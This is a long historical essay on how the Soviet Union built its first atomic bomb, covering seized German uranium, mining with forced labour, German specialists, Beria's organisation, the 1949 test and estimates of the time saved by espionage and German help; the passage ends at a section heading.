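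In mid-May two of the physicists found Nikolaus Riehl, Auer's chief scientist, in a village west of Berlin, where he had gone hoping the British or Americans would arrive first. They asked him to come to Berlin for a few days of discussions, but he did not get home for ten years. American bombers had hit Auer's factory at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, hard, but the Soviet team there still found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide, along with the technical specifications and contracts.

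Khariton and Kikoin had not heard about Oranienburg when they set off to look for uranium on their own. At a factory in the Berlin district of Grünau, Kikoin happened to talk to a young bookkeeper, who pointed out a building where the firm had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons, but not where to. In Potsdam they learned the name of the head of Rohes's Belgian office and had Soviet military counterintelligence arrest him. He admitted to the physicists that the uranium existed but would not tell them where it was. After a night with the counterintelligence officers, he said it was in a town called Neustadt.

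Khariton and Kikoin found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in the German town of Neustadt am Glewe. Germany had about 20 towns called Neustadt, ten of them in the Soviet zone, and they had already visited the other nine in the zone without success. In the warehouse of a leather tannery, they at first saw only barrels of lead, which the tannery used on hides. Then the chief engineer mentioned that another company had left some goods in the barrels alongside, and these contained the uranium oxide.

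### What 300 tons could fuel

Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that the search had brought the Soviet Union 300 tons of uranium oxide and other uranium compounds, and that this had substantially changed the prospects for the graphite reactor and every other uranium installation.

Pure uranium oxide is about 85 per cent uranium by weight, so the 300-ton haul contained at most about 255 tons of metal, and probably less because some of it consisted of other compounds, which usually contain less uranium. F-1 took 46 tons and the first load of the production reactor took 150, a total of 196 tons. At best, the haul could fill both reactors with about 59 tons left over, so the factories could lose nearly a quarter of the uranium in purifying and casting before they ran short.

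The conclusion depends on the total seized, and sources disagree about it. The individual finds Oleynikov describes add up to a little over 200 tons, while Shamberg mentions only about 100. If the total was 200 tons of oxide, it contained at most 170 tons of uranium, enough for F-1 and about four-fifths of the production reactor. Kurchatov's figure of 300 tons is the best available, because he was accounting for material his own project was using, and accounts of the search may well leave out smaller finds.

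The factory records fit the higher total better. Plant No. 12 at Elektrostal, near Moscow, made the uranium metal for both reactors, and it was still using the German stock almost two years after it started work. Its staff also had a reminder of where the stock came from. In November 1946 they found nearly a hundred times the permitted amount of boron, an impurity that stops a chain reaction, in the finished metal. Riehl remembered that Auer had kept its oxide in a shed that had once held boric acid, and that Soviet officers had scraped the floor clean to get every last bit. (The real cause was apparently a bad batch from the Moscow Graphite Plant.)

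### Mines in Saxony, Bohemia and Central Asia

A production reactor needs fresh uranium as long as it runs, so the seized stock could only start the programme. The Soviet Union obtained the rest from three mining regions, using some forced labour in all three.

The largest supply came from the Ore Mountains, on the Saxon side of the Czech border. Soviet-led prospecting began there on 14 September 1945, according to the chronology of Wismut, the German state company that now cleans up the old mines. The miners produced 17.2 tons of uranium in 1946. Output reached 145 tons in 1947 and passed 1,000 tons a year by 1950, according to *Wismut region, Germany*, a campaign group's account of the mines. In 1947 the Soviet government turned the operation into a company called Wismut, the German word for bismuth, a name that did not reveal that it mined uranium. Moscow counted the ore as war reparations,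 so it paid Germany nothing for it.

Andreev and colleagues report that Wismut delivered 2,478.8 tons of uranium from 1946 to 1950, while mines inside the Soviet Union delivered 1,072 tons. About 70 percent of the combined supply came from a region that Groves had left off his list.

Wismut achieved this with a very large workforce, about 200,000 people in 1950–51, and showed them very little concern. The company acknowledges poor working conditions and destructive exploitation in the early period in *The wild years*. Miners who had fled west described forced labour under threats that included losing their ration cards, according to *Uranium Mines*, a newspaper report from March 1948. Historians of the company see a shift towards volunteers in 1948, although indirect pressure continued. In September 1949, days after Truman's announcement, the authorities in the province of Mecklenburg were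 ordered to find another 20,000 workers by the end of the year, according to NZPA's *Russian Demand*. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites a company health report that counted 1,281 fatal accidents and 20,000 cases of injury or other damage to health in the second half of 1949.

Jáchymov, on the Czech side of the mountains, had been known for longer. Marie and Pierre Curie had used its ore in their experiments, and the town had built the Radium Palace hotel for patients who came to bathe in its radioactive water. The Red Army occupied the mines in August 1945. On 23 November Czechoslovakia signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the sole buyer of its uranium, at a price equal to the cost of production plus a normal profit. Zeman thinks the drafters may have copied the agreement Britain and the United States had made with Belgium the year before, which Soviet spies had presumably reported.

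Few Czech politicians understood what they had signed. In January 1946 the foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, told the first meeting of the United Nations that he hoped none of his country's uranium would be used for mass destruction. The Soviet delegates applauded, and his prime minister sent him an alarmed telegram. The mines were disappointing. They had yielded only fifteen to twenty tons of oxide a year before the war, and in August 1947 they met just 60 per cent of their target. In 1948 German prisoners of war made up 3,563 of the 7,966 employees. From March 1949 the new Communist government sent convicts as well. By January 1950, 3,980 prisoners were working in Jáchymov, 41.6 per cent of them for political offences.

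Most of the early effort inside the Soviet Union went into Central Asia. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the industry there to a radium mine that prospectors found at the end of the nineteenth century. In May 1945 the government set up a mining enterprise, Combine No. 6, across what are now Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. Convicts and deported people built many of its first mines. Shamberg gives its output as 66 tons of uranium in 1947, 135.7 in 1948 and 200.3 in 1949. By early 1950 the combine employed more than 18,000 people.

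In 1947 Combine No. 6 in Central Asia processed 176,600 tons of ore to get 66 tons of uranium, or nearly 2,700 tons of ore for each ton of uranium. Ores from the Congo and Canada required only fifty to a hundred tons. Groves was right that the Soviet deposits were far inferior and that only a government indifferent to expense would use them, but he didn't seriously consider that the Soviet government might do so.

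According to Wismut's chronology, RDS-1 used uranium from the Ore Mountains, and *Environmental policy in uranium ore mining at SAG/SDAG Wismut in the GDR* (Loewe-Hannatzsch, 2020) says that East German mining made it possible to develop the Soviet bomb quickly. But when F-1 started up in December 1946, Wismut had mined only 17.2 tons in total, so F-1 could hardly have run that year without the seized stock. By the end of 1947, Wismut and Combine No. 6 had together produced about 228 tons, more than the first loads of F-1 and the production reactor. Plant No. 12 had been processing rich imported ore since the first half of that year, and some Saxon uranium probably went into the production reactor when it started in June 1948. The seized stock therefore mattered most in 1946 and 1947, while the mines were still starting up, which fits Kurchatov's view that it saved about a year.

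### The German specialists

The search teams had orders to bring back people as well as uranium. Shamberg counts about 200 German specialists in the first wave, 33 of them with doctorates, and about 300 specialists and skilled workers by the end of 1948. Oleynikov gives nearly 300 Germans for one institute alone, but his source is what a scientist's son recalled half a century later.

Some of the specialists went willingly. Gustav Hertz, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1925, thought he could not compete with American physicists and did not want their charity. Manfred von Ardenne, an inventor with a private laboratory in Berlin, agreed in writing to continue his research in the Soviet Union. He flew to Moscow on 21 May, believing he would sign a contract there. Ten minutes after he left for the airport, about 100 soldiers arrived to pack up his laboratory, which filled some 750 boxes.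 Other specialists went because they were hungry or because armed men had come to their door. Karl-Heinrich Riewe stopped work in 1948, apparently hoping to be sent home, and was sentenced to 25 years in the camps.

In August 1945 Beria told von Ardenne that his new institute was to build the atomic bomb. Von Ardenne realised that he would never see Germany again if he built it, so he offered to work on separating uranium isotopes and leave the bomb to the Russians. Beria's committee agreed after half an hour's discussion. Soviet security rules also favoured keeping Germans out of bomb design, and none worked on the design of RDS-1.

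| Leader and place | Main task | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolaus Riehl, Plant No. 12 at Elektrostal | Uranium metal | Fuel for F-1 and the production reactor |
| Gustav Hertz, Institute G near Sukhumi in Georgia | Separating isotopes by diffusion | Theory for running the diffusion plant, which delivered after the first test |
| Manfred von Ardenne, Institute A in Sukhumi | Separating isotopes with magnets | A Soviet group's machine worked first |
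| Peter Thiessen, Institute A | Filters for diffusion plants | Factory production from 1949, for the next generation of machines |
| Max Steenbeck, Institute A | Centrifuges | Prototype plant in 1957 |
| Max Vollmer, an institute in Moscow | Heavy water | A plant in the Arctic that opened in 1952 and never ran well |
| Heinz Pose, Laboratory V in Obninsk | A new type of reactor | The original idea failed |

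Of the German groups, only Riehl's did work that RDS-1 depended on. Plant No. 12 had to turn uranium oxide into tons of extremely pure metal. Auer had done this in Germany, but no Soviet factory had. Riehl had 14 German specialists in a disused munitions works, and at first almost all their equipment came from Auer and other German factories. When a large vacuum furnace went missing, Zavenyagin found that it had gone to Siberia by mistake and sent a cargo plane to fetch it.

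The group started with Auer's methods and soon improved on them. Riehl learned from the Russian translation of the Smyth Report about a much faster way to purify uranium, and two of his colleagues had it ready to run by June 1946. This public book thus directly helped some of the engineers who needed it. Calcium for the next stage came by air from the German town of Bitterfeld. Shamberg reports that Soviet specialists boasted of solving the problem of uranium metal in six months, when the Americans had taken 23. The comparison is unfair because the Americans had no experienced team from another country to show them how.

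Soviet engineers could probably have managed without Riehl, though more slowly. A Moscow institute had cast its first ingot of pure uranium, weighing a little over a kilogram, by the end of 1944. Soviet scientists also contributed an important change to the process and a better furnace. By 1950 Plant No. 12 had nearly 10,000 workers, and the Germans there were advisers.

The other groups did useful work for later bombs. In October 1948 Hertz, Thiessen and a colleague went to the first diffusion plant, in the Urals, which was consuming uranium but delivering no product. They spent more than a month helping to find out why, and Thiessen proposed a treatment to protect the machinery from corrosion. The plant was still too late for RDS-1. Steenbeck's centrifuges also came too late, but they had the longest influence, since European and Japanese enrichment plants later drew on his team's work.

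The Stalin Prizes offer a rough check on this ranking, because the government usually gave them after a successful test to the people who had contributed to it. Riehl became a Hero of Socialist Labour and received a first-class Stalin Prize in November 1949, and two of his German colleagues received second-class prizes. Hertz and Thiessen did not receive theirs until 1951, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb containing uranium-235.

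German equipment was used more widely in the project than German scientists were. Soviet industry made few electronic parts in the late 1940s, so the instruments for the first test contained German resistors, relays and even wires, and the control board at the test site had 200 relays from a factory that had made V-2 rockets. Physicists did their calculations on imported German machines. Zavenyagin's officials fought the construction ministry for captured mills, which they wanted for crushing ore at the uranium mines and the ministry wanted for making cement. It is hard to say how much time all this equipment saved, but without it Soviet laboratories would have had to make or buy thousands of small things while they waited for the reactor.

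Oleynikov concludes that German specialists and materials sped up the Soviet project but were not essential to its success. This contradicts both the Americans who, in the 1950s, credited captured Germans with most Soviet achievements and the Soviet officials who dismissed the German contribution as insignificant. His conclusion holds up well for the scientists. He is less consistent about the uranium, because he also suggests that the seized stock may have made the project possible. The output of the mines supports the view that the seized uranium was not essential, since by the end of 1947 they had produced enough for both reactors. His argument about equipment is weaker. He thinks the Soviet Union would have bought what it needed from the West, as it had in the 1930s, and points out that Laboratory No. 2 bought $250,000 worth of American instruments even after May 1945. But relying on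 such purchases would have required Western governments to keep selling as the Cold War set in.

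## How the Soviet crash programme was organised and built

In August 1945 the Soviet Union had a description of the American plutonium bomb and a stock of German uranium, but no organisation big enough to use either. Laboratory No. 2 was still a small research institute. Shamberg writes that it had spent its first year in borrowed rooms at two other institutes before moving into the unfinished buildings of a medical institute on the edge of Moscow.

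### Why the wartime effort stayed small

The war with Germany took most of the country's scientists and materials, and the men in charge also had doubts. Before the invasion, most Soviet specialists thought that practical atomic energy was at least 15 to 20 years away. Stalin shared Beria's suspicion of the first spy reports because he didn't believe a bomb could be so powerful. Molotov supervised the work for most of the war with poor results, and Kurchatov was openly dissatisfied.

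Shortages of materials also delayed the reactors. Kurchatov had too little uranium and no heavy water for a heavy-water reactor, the alternative to a graphite one, according to The New York Review of Books' review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*.

Chernyshev concludes that an earlier crash programme would hardly have produced an earlier bomb, because Soviet mines yielded only 2 tons of uranium in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945. He is probably right about the first reactor, which had to wait for the German uranium. But much of the later work could have started without uranium, above all the training of specialists. At the end of 1945 the main Soviet institutes had about 340 physicists, about 140 of them working on nuclear physics, and just over 100 people in radiochemistry, the field needed to extract the plutonium. The government did not order special university courses until December 1945.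 The courses were turning out 760 specialists by 1949, too late to help much with the first bomb.

### The decree of 20 August 1945

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the decree that turned this small research effort into an industry. *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1945) lists nine members of the new Special Committee, with Beria as chairman. They included Georgy Malenkov, who ran the Communist Party's apparatus; Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran the State Planning Committee, which decided what every factory in the country would make; and Boris Vannikov, who had run munitions production during the war. Kurchatov and Kapitsa were the only physicists.

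The committee was responsible for everything from research and uranium mining, at home and abroad, to the finished bomb. The First Chief Directorate, which answered to the committee, ran the institutes and factories from day to day. Vannikov gave up his post as munitions minister to head the directorate, with Zavenyagin as his first deputy. A technical council of eleven members, eight of them scientists, examined research plans and designs before they reached the committee.

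The decree freed the programme from the usual controls. Its money came from the state budget under a single heading, "Special Expenditures", and it did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities. No one could interfere with the First Chief Directorate, or ask what it was doing, without permission from the State Defence Committee, the small wartime cabinet that Stalin chaired. Beria also took control of all foreign intelligence on the bomb. Someone wrote the most sensitive words into the decree by hand, apparently because the leaders did not trust their typists.

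The Special Committee's decisions had no legal force on their own. Its members agreed on a measure, Stalin signed it as head of the government, and about a week later it went to the ministries as a secret order. Chernyshev admires this speed, though it depended on Stalin's willingness to sign. Ministers then had to appear before the committee to report whether their factories had delivered.

### Priority in a ruined economy

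Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like. You won't be refused," according to an article on Holloway's research (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). To keep that promise, the government had to take resources away from other users.

The First Chief Directorate began by taking over existing organisations. It received Plant No. 12 from the munitions ministry and the Central Asian uranium mines from the security police. In September 1945 the Special Committee brought in 20 more research institutes, each with a specific job, and by 1951 there were 112. The munitions ministry became, on paper, a ministry of agricultural machinery, and Vannikov was also made its minister so he could use its factories for the bomb. Orders for parts also went to factories that made aircraft, guns and communications equipment.

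Shamberg, who had worked as an economist in the Soviet system, argues that the war had prepared industry for the atomic programme. By 1943 some 1,300 enterprises under 60 ministries and departments were making munitions, and their managers were used to changing products on orders from Moscow. The German invasion had wrecked much of the country, but the arms industry had grown throughout the war. It already had priority for machinery and skilled people, and the atomic programme took over that priority. This left Soviet civilians with a lower standard of living.

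Figures for the size of the workforce differ widely. Chernyshev gives 63,208 people for 1951, of whom 5,863 had a higher education. Holloway's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (2004), a review of a book by the industry veteran Arkadii Kruglov, gives hundreds of thousands for the late 1940s. The larger figure includes construction workers, many of whom were prisoners.

About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on construction at the plutonium complex in the Urals in 1947 and 1948. Another 7,000 prisoners helped to build the uranium separation plant further north, where they slept in wooden barracks that held about 150 men each. At first they had practically no construction machinery and did everything by hand. The first machines came in 1947, but most did not arrive until 1948 and 1949. A day on which a prisoner did 151 per cent of his daily quota counted as three days of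 his sentence.

This promise may have been worth little. Holloway, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, writes that the authorities freed very few of the prisoners in the uranium mines, even after they had served their sentences. The unofficial website Nuclear Weapon Archive claims that virtually none of the prisoners sent to the weapons complex left the camps alive. Holloway's statement is safer, since the authorities could keep people in remote places for years without killing them.

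The cost in roubles is much harder to establish. The single budget heading hid it at the time, and any total would understate the real cost considerably because the camps supplied labour for almost nothing.

### From the first chain reaction to the production reactor

Kurchatov started up F-1, the experimental reactor in Moscow, on 25 December 1946. It contained over 30,000 pieces of uranium. The reactor had no proper cooling system, so it could run at high power only in short bursts, but it gave the physicists small samples of plutonium and the measurements they needed for a larger reactor. Pervukhin remembered that it made everyone confident they were on the right course. Stalin ordered complete secrecy to keep foreign intelligence from learning how far the work had got.

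Two weeks later, on 9 January 1947, Stalin met the Special Committee and the leading scientists in the Kremlin. The 1945 plan had called for a bomb test in 1947, but it was now obvious that this would not happen. The government moved the date, and Chernyshev notes that no harsh punishments followed.

By then builders were already working on the plutonium complex. Chernyshev dates the order for it to 1 December 1945, more than a year before F-1 ran, although Shamberg puts the decision in September 1946. Either way, the government committed to a huge plant before anyone in the country had achieved a chain reaction. Chernyshev writes that in many parts of the programme, construction of the full-size factory began before the experimental one had produced reliable data, and that plentiful resources let the engineers correct their mistakes by trial and error.

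The Soviet programme built the factory while still testing the process, whereas an ordinary industrial ministry would have tested first. This saved time if the early guesses were roughly right but required expensive rebuilding if they were wrong. Soviet leaders had better grounds for taking this risk than the Americans had, because they knew that reactors of this type had worked in the United States.

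The gamble saved time at the reactor stage. The Soviet Union took 18 months to get from its first chain reaction to its first production reactor, compared with about 22 for the United States. But it then took 14 months to get from the production reactor to a bomb test, compared with about ten for the United States, which cancelled out the gain. One reason was that the United States had three production reactors by early 1945, while the Soviet Union made the plutonium for its first bomb with one.

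### The plutonium complex in the Urals

The complex, officially Combine No. 817, stood near the town of Kyshtym in the southern Urals, together with the closed city of Chelyabinsk-40. Its main parts were the production reactor (Reactor A), the chemical plant (Plant B) and the metal plant (Plant V).

Vannikov and Kurchatov lived near the site for more than a year while workers installed the reactor and started it up, and Beria visited regularly. Efim Slavsky became the complex's new director in July 1947. Four months later the head of the country's biggest engineering works replaced him, and Slavsky stayed on as chief engineer.

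The reactor started on 19 June 1948 and reached its planned power three days later, but then it broke down repeatedly. In January 1949 the engineers had to shut it down for major repairs and did not restart it until the end of March. It then ran for nearly 40 years.

The shutdown lasted two to three months, but it probably delayed the bomb by less than that. Plant B received its first irradiated uranium on 22 December 1948, just before the repairs began, and delivered its first plutonium to Plant V on 26 February 1949, while the reactor was still shut down. The chemists could therefore work on uranium that had already been in the reactor, but not indefinitely, because each ton yielded only about 100 grams of plutonium.

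Builders started work on Plant B in December 1946, a year before a Soviet laboratory could give Kurchatov even micrograms of plutonium in solution. The Radium Institute in Leningrad therefore had to develop an industrial process for a substance its chemists had hardly seen. The staff of Plant V had even less time to learn their work. They made their first piece of plutonium metal, weighing 8.7 grams, on 14 April 1949, and had the parts for the bomb ready at the beginning of August.

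This speed damaged the health of the workers at the complex. Chernyshev writes that hundreds of them received radiation doses of around 1,000 roentgens, and that half of these were girls and young women. A dose that large would normally kill a person who received it all at once, so those who survived must have accumulated it over months or years. Chernyshev's admission is more convincing because his article celebrates the programme and comes from inside the Russian weapons industry. He does not say how many of these people fell ill or died.

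The leaders knew that radiation was dangerous. The First Chief Directorate's scientific council had set up a section for medical and sanitary control in April 1946, two years before the reactor started. But according to Kruglov's history, as Holloway describes it, the industry neglected its workers' health and safety and damaged the environment because it was determined to get quick results. From 1949 the complex discharged liquid radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied villages downstream with water.

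### The bomb laboratory at Sarov

On 9 April 1946 the government created a separate laboratory to design and build the bomb, Design Bureau No. 11 (KB-11), later known as Arzamas-16. Khariton was its chief designer. Stalin wanted it near Moscow but at least 400 kilometres away, and officials chose Sarov, a small forest town with a munitions factory and a disused monastery. Khariton told Higgins that when he arrived that April, a detachment of security police had already ringed the area with barbed wire. Camp prisoners built much of the new centre. The town disappeared from maps, and its residents were not allowed to mention its old name.

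In June 1946 the government ordered KB-11 to finish designing the main parts of a plutonium bomb and a uranium-235 bomb by 1 July 1947, and to have experimental models of both by 1 September. Kurchatov and Khariton were among the five men who had proposed this plan, according to Wilson Center Digital Archive's *USSR Council of Ministers Resolution No. 1286-525ss/op* (1946), so the politicians had not simply imposed the dates. But the plan was far too optimistic. KB-11's research laboratories started work only in the spring of 1947, and that year it had 36 researchers and 86 engineers and technicians in a staff of 1,285.

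In February 1948 the Soviet government issued a new decree acknowledging that KB-11 had missed its deadlines, and attributed the delay to the novelty of the work and unforeseen difficulties. The decree set new deadlines, which the programme also missed.

| Milestone | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| First bomb test | 1947, in the plan of 1945 | 29 August 1949 |
| Design of the main parts of RDS-1 | 1 July 1947 | Last design problems solved by January 1949 |
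| RDS-1 ready for testing | 1 September 1947, later 1 March 1949 | August 1949 |
| Uranium-235 bomb ready for testing | 1 September 1947, later 1 December 1949 | Tested in 1951 |

RDS-1 was two years late by the first timetable and six months late by the second. KB-11's own delays probably made little difference to the test date, because its designers had solved their problems by January 1949, seven months before Plant V finished the plutonium parts. Plant V received its first plutonium from the chemical plant only three days before the bomb's official deadline of 1 March 1949. The supply of plutonium set the date, and the designers used the wait to test everything else. They set off more than 100 tons of conventional explosives at Sarov while developing the bomb.

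Secrecy made the work more awkward. Decrees used code words, calling the bomb a "rocket engine" and plutonium "heavy fuel", and people in one group did not know what the group next door was doing. Khariton and a colleague told a story about a manager at KB-11, in Sarov, who did not know that his own centre had built the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. In the story, he leaned on the device in August 1953, shortly before its test, and complained that the government had just announced a hydrogen weapon made at some other centre so secret that nobody at Sarov had heard of it.

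### The test of 29 August 1949

Work on a test site began in 1947 on a waterless plain about 170 kilometres west of Semipalatinsk. The builders laid out a circular field with a radius of ten kilometres and a tower for the bomb at the centre. To measure the bomb's effects, they put up houses, a railway bridge and a stretch of power line, and dug shafts at different depths to imitate an underground railway. Soldiers brought in 53 aircraft and 25 tanks and self-propelled guns. An area for biological experiments held more than 1,500 animals.

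Beria arrived on 26 August. According to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*, the team finished assembling the device at three in the morning on the 29th and moved the explosion forward by an hour because of bad weather. The bomb went off at seven. Beria embraced Kurchatov and told him it would have been a great misfortune if it hadn't worked. Then he began to worry that it might not have been a real atomic explosion. He telephoned a physicist at another observation post who had watched an American test at Bikini Atoll in 1946, and asked whether this one looked the same and whether Kurchatov was bluffing. He called Stalin only after the physicist had reassured him.

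Twenty minutes after the explosion, two lead-lined tanks drove to the centre of the field to measure the radiation. In their first report to Stalin, Beria and Kurchatov put the blast at no less than 10,000 tons of TNT. The later figure is 22,000 tons, about the same as the Nagasaki bomb.

The rewards were enormous by Soviet standards. Khariton received a million roubles, a car, a town house, a country house and free travel for his family. More than 30 people became Heroes of Socialist Labour, the highest civilian honour. The leading scientists also won the right to have their children educated at any Soviet institution. Friends who had used this right told Shamberg that several of the scientists had asked for it. Education was already free, but many of the scientists were Jewish, and in 1949 universities were turning Jewish applicants away.

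Veterans of the programme believed that Beria had also prepared for failure by drawing up a list that divided the participants into groups by importance. If the test failed, the first group would be shot, the second would get 25 years in prison, and the rest would get shorter sentences. The details are doubtful because the story rests on conversations that people said they had overheard. The New York Review of Books also mentions a list, but only of scientific leaders to be arrested.

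### Terror and competence

Although Khariton had good reason to fear Beria, he told Higgins that "this terrible man was an excellent organiser", who knew nothing about physics but quickly understood what the scientists needed and helped them get it. Once, when a commission came to Sarov to arrest a laboratory supervisor, Khariton telephoned Beria. Beria asked whether the man was very useful and, on hearing that he was, told the commission to leave him alone. The story is less flattering than Khariton may have intended, because the secret police had created the problem Beria solved.

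Kapitsa's letter to Stalin of November 1945, which likened Beria to a conductor who can't read the score, is the classic criticism of Beria's leadership of the programme. But the full text, published only in the 1990s, also calls him very energetic, quick to grasp a situation and good at telling what mattered from what didn't. Kapitsa objected mainly that Beria and his colleagues behaved like supermen and treated physicists as assistants. He proposed attaching leading scientists to the senior officials to make sure that the officials' decisions made scientific sense, and had offered to teach Beria physics himself.

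The two men agreed that Beria was able but ignorant, and differed on whether his ignorance did much harm. It probably did little harm to the first bomb, because the American example had already settled the largest scientific choices and most of the remaining problems were about supply and construction. Beria had run arms production during the war and was good at solving such problems. Chernyshev adds that in practice the scientists drew up the programmes and deadlines, and the plan for KB-11 supports this. However, Shamberg finds that high officials often distrusted the scientists' advice.

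It is harder to show that fear made anyone work faster. The best-documented threat concerns the uranium separation plant in the Urals, where Hertz and Thiessen tried to help in late 1948. Beria listened to Kikoin, who was in charge of the technology, and gave him and his colleagues three months to fix the plant. He told them to "prepare rusks", meaning dried bread to take to prison. Then he arranged for leading chemists to advise them. The engineers changed some of the machinery, fitted new electric motors and built a workshop to supply dry air. Even so, the plant missed his deadline by many months, and its first product was still not enriched enough for a bomb. Kikoin was not imprisoned, and he later received the country's highest civilian honour twice.

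The Manhattan Project also counts against the idea that terror was essential, because it built a bomb slightly faster without threatening anyone with execution. Many Soviet physicists needed no threats. Andrei Sakharov, who joined the weapons work in 1948 and later became a dissident, wrote forty years afterwards that he and his colleagues had thought the work absolutely necessary for a balance in the world. The bomb also protected physicists from ideological control. Marxist philosophers tried to impose it on modern physics in the late 1940s, as Trofim Lysenko had disastrously done in genetics, but the authorities stopped them because they needed the physicists.

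Terror probably mattered more outside the laboratories. Ministers facing shortages gave up factories and materials because they were afraid to refuse Beria, and the camps supplied tens of thousands of forced labourers for construction. Gordin thinks American observers failed to account for how much Stalin could achieve through coercion.

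## How many years each source of help saved

Estimates of the time saved by the Soviet atomic programme range from one to three years for spying and from one to five years for German help. The two cannot be added to date an unaided Soviet test (the highest figures would give 1957), because the estimates are based on comparisons with different hypothetical programmes, and because help with one part of a project often doesn't make the whole project finish sooner.

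### Who made the estimates

*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) gives an early figure. The staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy compiled the report about a year after a British court convicted Fuchs. The figure counts the help of Fuchs, Greenglass and two physicists who had worked in Canada, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo. May, a Briton, gave a Soviet officer laboratory samples of uranium. Pontecorvo, an Italian-born reactor specialist, disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950. Burr (2009) gives his figure in passing in a history of how the Americans detected Joe-1, citing Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*.

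| Estimate by | Help counted | Time saved | Saved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khariton, speaking to Higgins | Stolen American plans | Two or three years | The first test |
| Burr | Spying on the American programme | One or two years | Building the bomb |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Fuchs, Greenglass, May and Pontecorvo | At least 18 months | The whole programme, as it stood in 1951 |
| Federation of American Scientists | Western scientists who spied | About two years | The work of Soviet atomic scientists |
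| Kurchatov, as Khariton reported it | Uranium found in Germany in 1945 | One year | The first reactor, or the whole project |
| Oleynikov | All German resources | Up to five years | The whole programme |

Khariton gave the highest estimate for spying, which is more believable because, as the bomb's chief designer, he had more reason than most to give a low one. But his quarrel with the KGB was mainly about the hydrogen bomb, and giving the spies generous credit for the first bomb may have helped people believe him about the hydrogen bomb. He also saw the programme from the design laboratory, where the stolen plans were most useful.

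Other Russians put the gain lower, mostly without giving a number. The official Soviet position had implied no gain at all. Later the foreign intelligence service told The Moscow Times that physicists had done most of the work, even though the service stood to benefit from claiming more credit for itself. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, thought national pride was at stake as well as the standing of two institutions. He saw the dispute as reflecting a deeper question of whether Russian scientists had made a real contribution, or whether Russia would always have to steal or borrow from the West to keep up.

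The congressional staff based their figure of 18 months on an analogy with the American programme. They estimated that if the United States had known early in the war what Moscow knew by the end of 1945, its programme would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951. But the Americans would have gained that time largely by avoiding false leads. They had built three plants to produce uranium-235, each using a different method, and after the war relied almost entirely on one. The Soviet Union also had to overcome shortages of ore and factories, which it could not do just by knowing the right method.

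The staff also misjudged which secrets mattered. They thought Fuchs knew more about making uranium-235 than about making plutonium, and that Moscow would have had a broad gap in its knowledge of reactors unless Pontecorvo had filled it. They were apparently unaware that the GRU had delivered drawings of the Chicago reactor in 1944. Their estimate therefore gives too much weight to uranium-235, which RDS-1 did not use, and too little to the reactor that made its plutonium. One error raises the estimate and the other lowers it, so 18 months may be about right by luck. The committee also had an interest of its own. In its foreword, it stressed that no spy was known to have breached American defences since mid-1946, when Congress passed the law creating the committee.

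The Federation of American Scientists attributes its two-year estimate to "some estimates" that it does not name, so its figure adds little to the others.

Kurchatov's estimate that the German uranium saved a year is second-hand, reported by Khariton, who had found some of the uranium himself. Oleynikov applies the estimate to the whole atomic project, but Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the year was saved in building the first experimental reactor. Holloway's version is easier to believe, because the mines were producing large amounts of uranium by the time the production reactor needed fuel.

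Oleynikov's estimate that German help saved up to five years covers equipment and specialists as well as uranium. He seems to assume that a programme without this help would have taken about ten years, as some Americans forecast, but that forecast turned out badly wrong. The output of the mines is a better check. By Shamberg's figures, the Central Asian mines alone had produced about 202 tons of uranium by the end of 1948 and were adding about 200 tons a year. Even if the factories had wasted a quarter of it, that would have filled both F-1 and the production reactor by about the spring of 1949, roughly a year late. So without German uranium, either seized or mined, the Soviet Union would have lost a year or somewhat more at this stage. This calculation leaves out Riehl's group and the German instruments, but they would have to account for another three or four years to bring the total to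 five.

### Two chains and one date

A bomb test can't take place until both the design and enough plutonium are ready. Suppose, as an invented example, that the plutonium will be ready in mid-1949. Without help, the designers would also finish then, but stolen plans let them finish in mid-1947. The spies have saved two years of design work, but the test still has to wait until mid-1949 for the plutonium.

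Now suppose the designers are slower and would need until mid-1951 without stolen plans. Seized uranium also makes the plutonium available a year earlier.

| Help received | Design ready | Plutonium ready | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | mid-1951 | mid-1950 | mid-1951 |
| Stolen plans only | mid-1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1950 |
| Seized uranium only | mid-1951 | mid-1949 | mid-1951 |
| Both | mid-1948 | mid-1949 | mid-1949 |

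With both kinds of help, this invented programme tested its bomb in mid-1949. Without the stolen plans, the test would have slipped to mid-1951, so a historian could correctly credit the spies with two years. Without the uranium, it would have slipped to mid-1950, so another could correctly credit the uranium with one. These figures add up to three years, but the two kinds of help together saved only two. The uranium would have saved no time without the plans, because the design would have been late anyway. Khariton's estimate for the spies and Kurchatov's for the uranium could likewise both be right without the total saving being three or four years.

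The designers had solved their last problems by January 1949, seven months before the plutonium parts were ready, so the first seven months of any design time saved did not make the explosion happen sooner. If the stolen plans saved Khariton's team two or three years of design work, they brought the explosion forward by 17 to 29 months.

Even this assumes that the team would have needed until 1951 or 1952 to finish its own bomb. The successful test of its own design in September 1951 only weakly supports that assumption, because the team had put the design aside to copy the American one and might have finished it sooner by working on it from the start. A shortage of plutonium may also have delayed the 1951 test. Khariton suggested to Higgins that plutonium was so scarce that Moscow had no bombs between its first two tests, although Chernyshev counts five by March 1950.

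Holloway thinks that if the Soviet Union had produced highly enriched uranium earlier, its first bomb would have used uranium rather than plutonium. The stolen reports on isotope separation might then have brought the test forward. They didn't, because the plant built to use the method ran into so much trouble.

### What the stolen papers did for the plutonium

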